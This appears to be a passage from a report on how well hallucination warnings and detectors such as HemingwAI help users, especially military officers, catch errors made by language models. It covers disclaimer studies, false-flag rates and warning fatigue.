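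*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) describes an experiment with 186 Turkish medical students that found no effect from such a notice. The students diagnosed three ambiguous cases and then saw contrary advice attributed to ChatGPT. They changed 15.9% of their diagnoses with the notice and 15.3% without it. Students kept most of their diagnoses even without the notice, so it had little room to make them more cautious. The margin of error is also wide enough that the notice could have halved or doubled the rate of changes.

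A stronger warning may have the wrong effect. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment by Spearing and others in which a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but did not reduce the influence of particular false statements. An officer who responded this way would use the model less and be no better at catching its errors.

Some companies have dropped their medical disclaimers. In O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, the researcher Pat Pataranutaporn predicts that this will make people worry less about hallucinations and use chatbots more. If this prediction, which is an expert's opinion rather than a measured result, is right, standing notices like these discourage use, even though there is little evidence that they help people find errors.

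### HemingwAI and its false flags

A hallucination detector is more useful than a standing notice because it marks particular statements. HemingwAI, which Adams and Banerjee proposed for US defense use in April 2026, breaks a model's answer into separate claims and searches a library of trusted documents for passages about each one. It then labels each claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. The confidence score is the share of claims that the library supports, which in one example was 18 of 22, or 81.8%. A second, smaller model rates the answer for relevance, completeness and subjectivity.

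HemingwAI thus combines several of the remedies. Its labels are a graded alert, and it links each supported or contradicted claim to the relevant page. In a demonstration with army manuals, a model expanded the abbreviation PIR as "Productive Intelligence Requirement". HemingwAI marked this as a contradiction and linked to the paragraph with the correct term, "Priority Intelligence Requirements".

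Adams and Banerjee tested the detector on random samples of 100 question-and-answer pairs from a public collection of about 15,000. It separated true answers from hallucinations 11% to 21% more accurately than Llama 3.2, an older and fairly weak model, did on its own. Accuracy combines missed hallucinations with false flags, so this result does not show how many flags would be false. Experts from the company that built HemingwAI also tried it and reported that it largely agreed with their judgment, but the trial did not measure whether users responded to the flags.

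The effect of rarity on alarms applies to these flags too. Suppose a detector catches 90% of wrong claims and mistakenly flags 10% of right ones, and a brief contains 22 claims.

| Share of claims that are wrong | True flags per brief | False flags per brief | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 2% | 0.4 | 2.2 | 16% |
| 0.5% | 0.1 | 2.2 | 4% |

As the language model improves, the detector becomes less believable, although it has not changed. The detector can still be worth using. In the middle row, an officer who checks only the flagged claims looks up two or three per brief instead of 22 and finds 90% of the errors. But an officer who checked only 16% of the flagged claims, as probability matching predicts, would find about 14% of the errors. Links make checking quick, so most officers would probably keep checking until they had too much other work.

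Many of HemingwAI's flags would be nuisance alarms rather than false ones. "Unverifiable" means only that the library contains no support for a claim, and a library of army manuals has nothing on this morning's weather or the enemy's position last night. A score of 81.8% could therefore mean four invented claims or four true ones about current events. If officers learned to dismiss "unverifiable" and look only at contradictions, they would also miss many citations of invented manuals, because a trusted library is unlikely to contain anything that contradicts them.

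Buyers may not give false alarms enough weight either. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) asked people in a laboratory how much they would pay for warnings of a harmful event. When the event was unlikely, people did not lower their offers enough to reflect the cost of extra false alarms. They seemed to treat false alarms and misses as the same kind of error. A headquarters that chose a detector this way could end up with one that its staff soon ignored.

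No published study seems to have followed users for weeks to see whether they come to ignore warnings about hallucinations. The nearest evidence concerns computer security. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which presents an interface for exposing manipulative tactics in language models, cites work by Anderson and others on why the brain habituates to security warnings. Users seem especially likely to habituate to a notice that looks the same on every page, while a flag placed only on particular claims at least changes position from one brief to the next.

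HemingwAI's developers plan to let users rate each claim with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to improve the detector. They could also use those ratings and a record of which links officers opened to see whether officers were checking fewer flags each month. To tell whether a decline came from fatigue or good judgment, the developers would need to know how many of the unopened flags were correct.
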